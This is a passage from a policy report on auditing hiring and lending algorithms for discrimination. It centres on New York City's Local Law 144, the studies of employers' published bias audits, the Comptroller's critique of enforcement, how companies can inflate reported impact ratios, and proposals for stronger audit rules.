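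In tests on census and mortgage data, the actual gains became tiny much sooner, after about 60 models and sometimes fewer than 10. But the certificate covers only one way of producing models. A vendor could retrain the hiring tool 1,000 times with career breaks as an input and never discover that removing that input helps. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) makes a related criticism of searches that stay within one type of model. A reasonable search should therefore vary the inputs and model types before doing much retraining.

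Current practice falls well short of this. Most of the lenders' staff who spoke to Black, Bogen and colleagues relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model. Several considered it inadequate for complex models, in which many inputs can carry the same information. A few described searching thousands of candidate models, allowing a performance loss of 1–2%. Even when a search succeeds, executives can decide that the alternative costs too much. The sample is not representative and includes nobody from smaller lenders, but these accounts suggest that a duty to search would have little effect without rules on how to search and when to adopt the result.

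The interviews also suggest that inspections matter more than lawsuits. A lawyer at one institution said it documented its searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant regulatory examination. Much of that pressure has gone, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau no longer recognises disparate impact in credit. In *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), Venable expects mortgage lenders to keep testing, since the Fair Housing Act still applies to them. Some other lenders may cut back, partly because a record of choosing a model to help one group could support a discrimination claim by another.

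EU law puts more of the burden of proof on the organisation. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest indirect discrimination, the organisation has to prove that its practice was necessary. It would struggle to do that if it had never compared its model with another. But EU law does not specify how many models an organisation must try or how much accuracy it must give up, so a national judge would have to decide whether its search for alternatives was good enough.

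## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. The law prescribes a metric, the impact ratio, but sets no passing score. Researchers have found few published audits, and the agency that enforces the law missed most of the problems in them.

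### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants or employees up for promotion in the city. It covers this software only when it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In 2023 the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, adopted a rule that narrows this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

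Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by combining a hiring tool's score with ratings from two recruiters. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and each rating for 30%, but not if all three count equally.

The rule also leaves out software that only transcribes or converts text, such as a program that reads a résumé from a PDF. According to DCWP's guidance, the law does not cover searches of a résumé database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet.

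### What the audit must calculate

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each category. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor makes separate comparisons by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using the categories in the federal workforce reports. The comparisons do not cover age or disability.

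The rule contains a worked example with about 2,600 applicants. These are some of its rows:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Native American women are the only category in the example with a ratio below 0.80, the four-fifths rule's threshold. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. New York City's rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the category's size and rate. This avoids alarming ratios based on a handful of people, but in practice it mostly removes the ratios for Native American and Pacific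 Islander applicants.

In another of the rule's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144 because, according to DCWP's guidance, the law does not require any specific action in response to the results. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces it.

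Auditors must normally use data from the tool's actual use, which can come from several employers. If there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit, they may use test data, and DCWP lets them decide how much is too little. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex from other information, so they cannot use the estimation methods common in lending.

An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But nobody licenses auditors, and the companies they audit choose and pay them.

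Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each category. The employer must also report how many people are missing from the calculations because their sex or race is unknown. It must give city residents who apply at least ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool, but it does not have to offer them another way to apply. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

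### What employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study, *Null Compliance*, found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little information about shops or restaurants.

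A missing audit is hard to interpret, which is what the study's title refers to. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided its tool is exempt, or may have posted the audit where nobody can find it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer used these tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement.

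In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These appeared in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had posted one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law does not cover all such software.

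*Null Compliance* counted nine impact ratios below 0.80 out of 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. Both findings can be right, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. Some of the low ratios probably reflect chance in small categories. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so an audit by sex alone would have missed them.

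### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits.

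DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply, and would have missed any that used a tool but published nothing.

Complaints could have exposed such employers, but DCWP received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A better helpline might not produce many more complaints, though, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them or that the employer should have published an audit.

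DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office when reviewing bias audits, and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller's staff had found. DCWP said it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because DCWP waited for complaints and received two, so it was unlikely to see such evidence.

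WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, has run DCWP for about ten months, and that the agency now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm expects more data-driven investigations and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

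The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. Hoodline reported in May on a bill that would create a city AI office with an online complaint portal. These steps should make better enforcement possible, but it is not yet clear whether DCWP checks bias audits more thoroughly than it did in 2025.

### Why the law produced so little

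Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. When an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. DCWP could find out, because its commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it would have to investigate employers that have published nothing.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results to themselves. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas failing to publish has rarely had any consequence. *Null Compliance* calculates that even a full year of maximum fines would come to $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit but not posted it. Some also said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. If employers withhold unfavourable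 audits, the published ones make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants had not given their race or sex. To see how much this matters, let x be the number of people whose group is unknown, and suppose that all of them belong to the group in question:

Lowest possible rate = selected / (applicants + x)

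Highest possible rate = (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The hiring tool from the earlier example advances 90 of the 400 people in group B. If another 100 applicants of unknown group all belonged to group B, the group's selection rate could be from 18% (90/500) to 38% (190/500), depending on how many of them advanced. Group A's rate is 30%, so the impact ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that reported how many people were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people were distributed across groups like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still too high for a reader to accept the published ratios without question.

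### How a bias test can be gamed

A company can improve its published result without treating anyone differently. The hiring tool's true impact ratio is 0.75, but the employer could report a higher one in several ways:

| Choice | Example | Reported ratio | Does Local Law 144 prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Add the results of an employer with twice as many applicants, which advances 30% of group A and 29% of group B | 0.89 | No, if both employers contribute their data |
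| Metric | Report the share scoring above the median, which is 50% in both groups | 1.00 | No, the rule prescribes this metric for tools that give scores |
| Grouping | Merge group B with 600 people from a third group, who advance at 30% | 0.90 | Yes, the rule prescribes the categories |
| Model version | Audit a version that ignores career breaks, but keep using the old one | 0.82 | In principle, but the summary does not need a version number |

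The metric makes the largest difference because the employer interviews only the top 27.5% of applicants. The two groups can have equal shares above the median even if group A has far more people near the top. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores because employers set different cut-offs.

Pooling data from several employers is sensible when each has few applicants, but it can hide an individual employer's results. Gerchick and colleagues found matching results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. The law allows employers to share an audit, but readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

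About 16% of the reports relied on test data, some of which had little to do with real applicants. In one report, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports, so readers could not use them to tell whether anything had changed.

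Auditors also differed over which group to use for comparison. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the comparison group has the highest rate. Suppose the hiring tool advanced 40% of a small third group. Group B's ratio would be 0.56 measured against that group, but 0.75 if the auditor excluded it and used group A instead. Excluding a very small group can be legitimate, because its rate is unreliable.

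One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit from that firm in which a tool failed in any respect. Because they worked from public documents, they could show how much freedom auditors had, but could not determine how much each choice changed the results or whether anyone intended to mislead.

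### Tools assembled from several vendors

A hiring system often combines products from different companies. One vendor's software extracts information from résumés, another's ranks the applicants, and the employer adds its own filters. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) review research and legislation on such systems in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They argue that bias can arise from how the parts interact, even when each seems unbiased on its own.

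Suppose the résumé reader fails to find employment dates for 10% of group A and 30% of group B, perhaps because more people in group B use a foreign résumé format. The employer's filter rejects everyone whose dates weren't found, and the ranking software advances 30% of the remaining applicants in each group. The whole system advances 27% of group A and 21% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.78, but an audit of the ranking software alone would give a ratio of 1.00. The résumé reader would probably not need an audit, because DCWP's rule excludes software that only converts text.

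Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for the audit, but they usually cannot inspect their vendors' software. Vendors have no duties under the law and can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Job sites such as LinkedIn may hold applicant data that the auditor needs, but they have no duty to share it. The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on the provider, which may not know what filters each employer uses.

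Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that no single company can see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperate. That seems too pessimistic about detecting a disparity. The employer knows who applied and who got an interview, so if it also knows each applicant's group, it can calculate the ratio of 0.78 without seeing any code. Finding the cause is harder, but in this example the vendors and the employer could correct the missing dates and run the same applications again, and the gap would disappear. A law could therefore require the employer to test the whole system and each vendor to help trace any disparity.

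### Designing a better audit

Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with DCWP, the enforcement agency, before they use a tool, and DCWP to publish all the audits in one place. They spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and sometimes found that a new one had replaced the old one at the same web address. A public register would solve both problems cheaply. It would be better for the register to cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, not just those that employers consider subject to the law, and to include a short reason for any claimed exemption. DCWP could then check the reasons and ask vendors for lists of their customers.

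Auditors also need better access to the tools. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like over a remote connection, without seeing the model's internal workings. An auditor could then submit the same résumé in several formats and discover the missing dates. But better access would not make auditors more willing to upset the clients who pay them. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution in which companies and their outside auditors reported false data. A city could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to employers and paying the auditors from a common fund.

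New York fixed the metric in advance but left employers and auditors too much freedom over the data. A stricter rule would also make the employer file the model version, the cut-off, the comparison groups and the period covered before the auditor calculates any results.

A regulator could also test the tools itself, using applications that the vendors have never seen. It would run the same applications through every tool, so the results would be comparable and no company could choose its own sample. However, the test applications might not resemble the ones a particular employer receives, and the test would miss the effect of that employer's filters. This approach therefore seems best for widely used products, with each employer's own results as a second check. It would also take more technical skill than DCWP showed in its review of the 32 companies.

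Even a good yearly audit can become outdated, because vendors update their models and employers move their cut-offs. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend continuous monitoring, but more frequent tests produce more false alarms, and each test would cover fewer applicants. An employer with 1,200 applicants a year would have only about 100 a month, too few to detect anything but a very large gap. Large vendors could test monthly with a stricter significance level, while small employers could test yearly and after any important change to the tool or cut-off.

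Employers would still have a reason to hide a bad result. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has protected employers from liability for audits they publish under a local law. Such protection would encourage publication but could deprive rejected applicants of some of their best evidence. Larger fines for failing to publish would encourage publication without taking that evidence away. *Null Compliance* also notes that Local Law 144 does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant. If the city counted each of the 1,200 applicants as a violation, the employer could owe up to about $1.8 million, and publishing a ratio of 0.75 might look cheaper.
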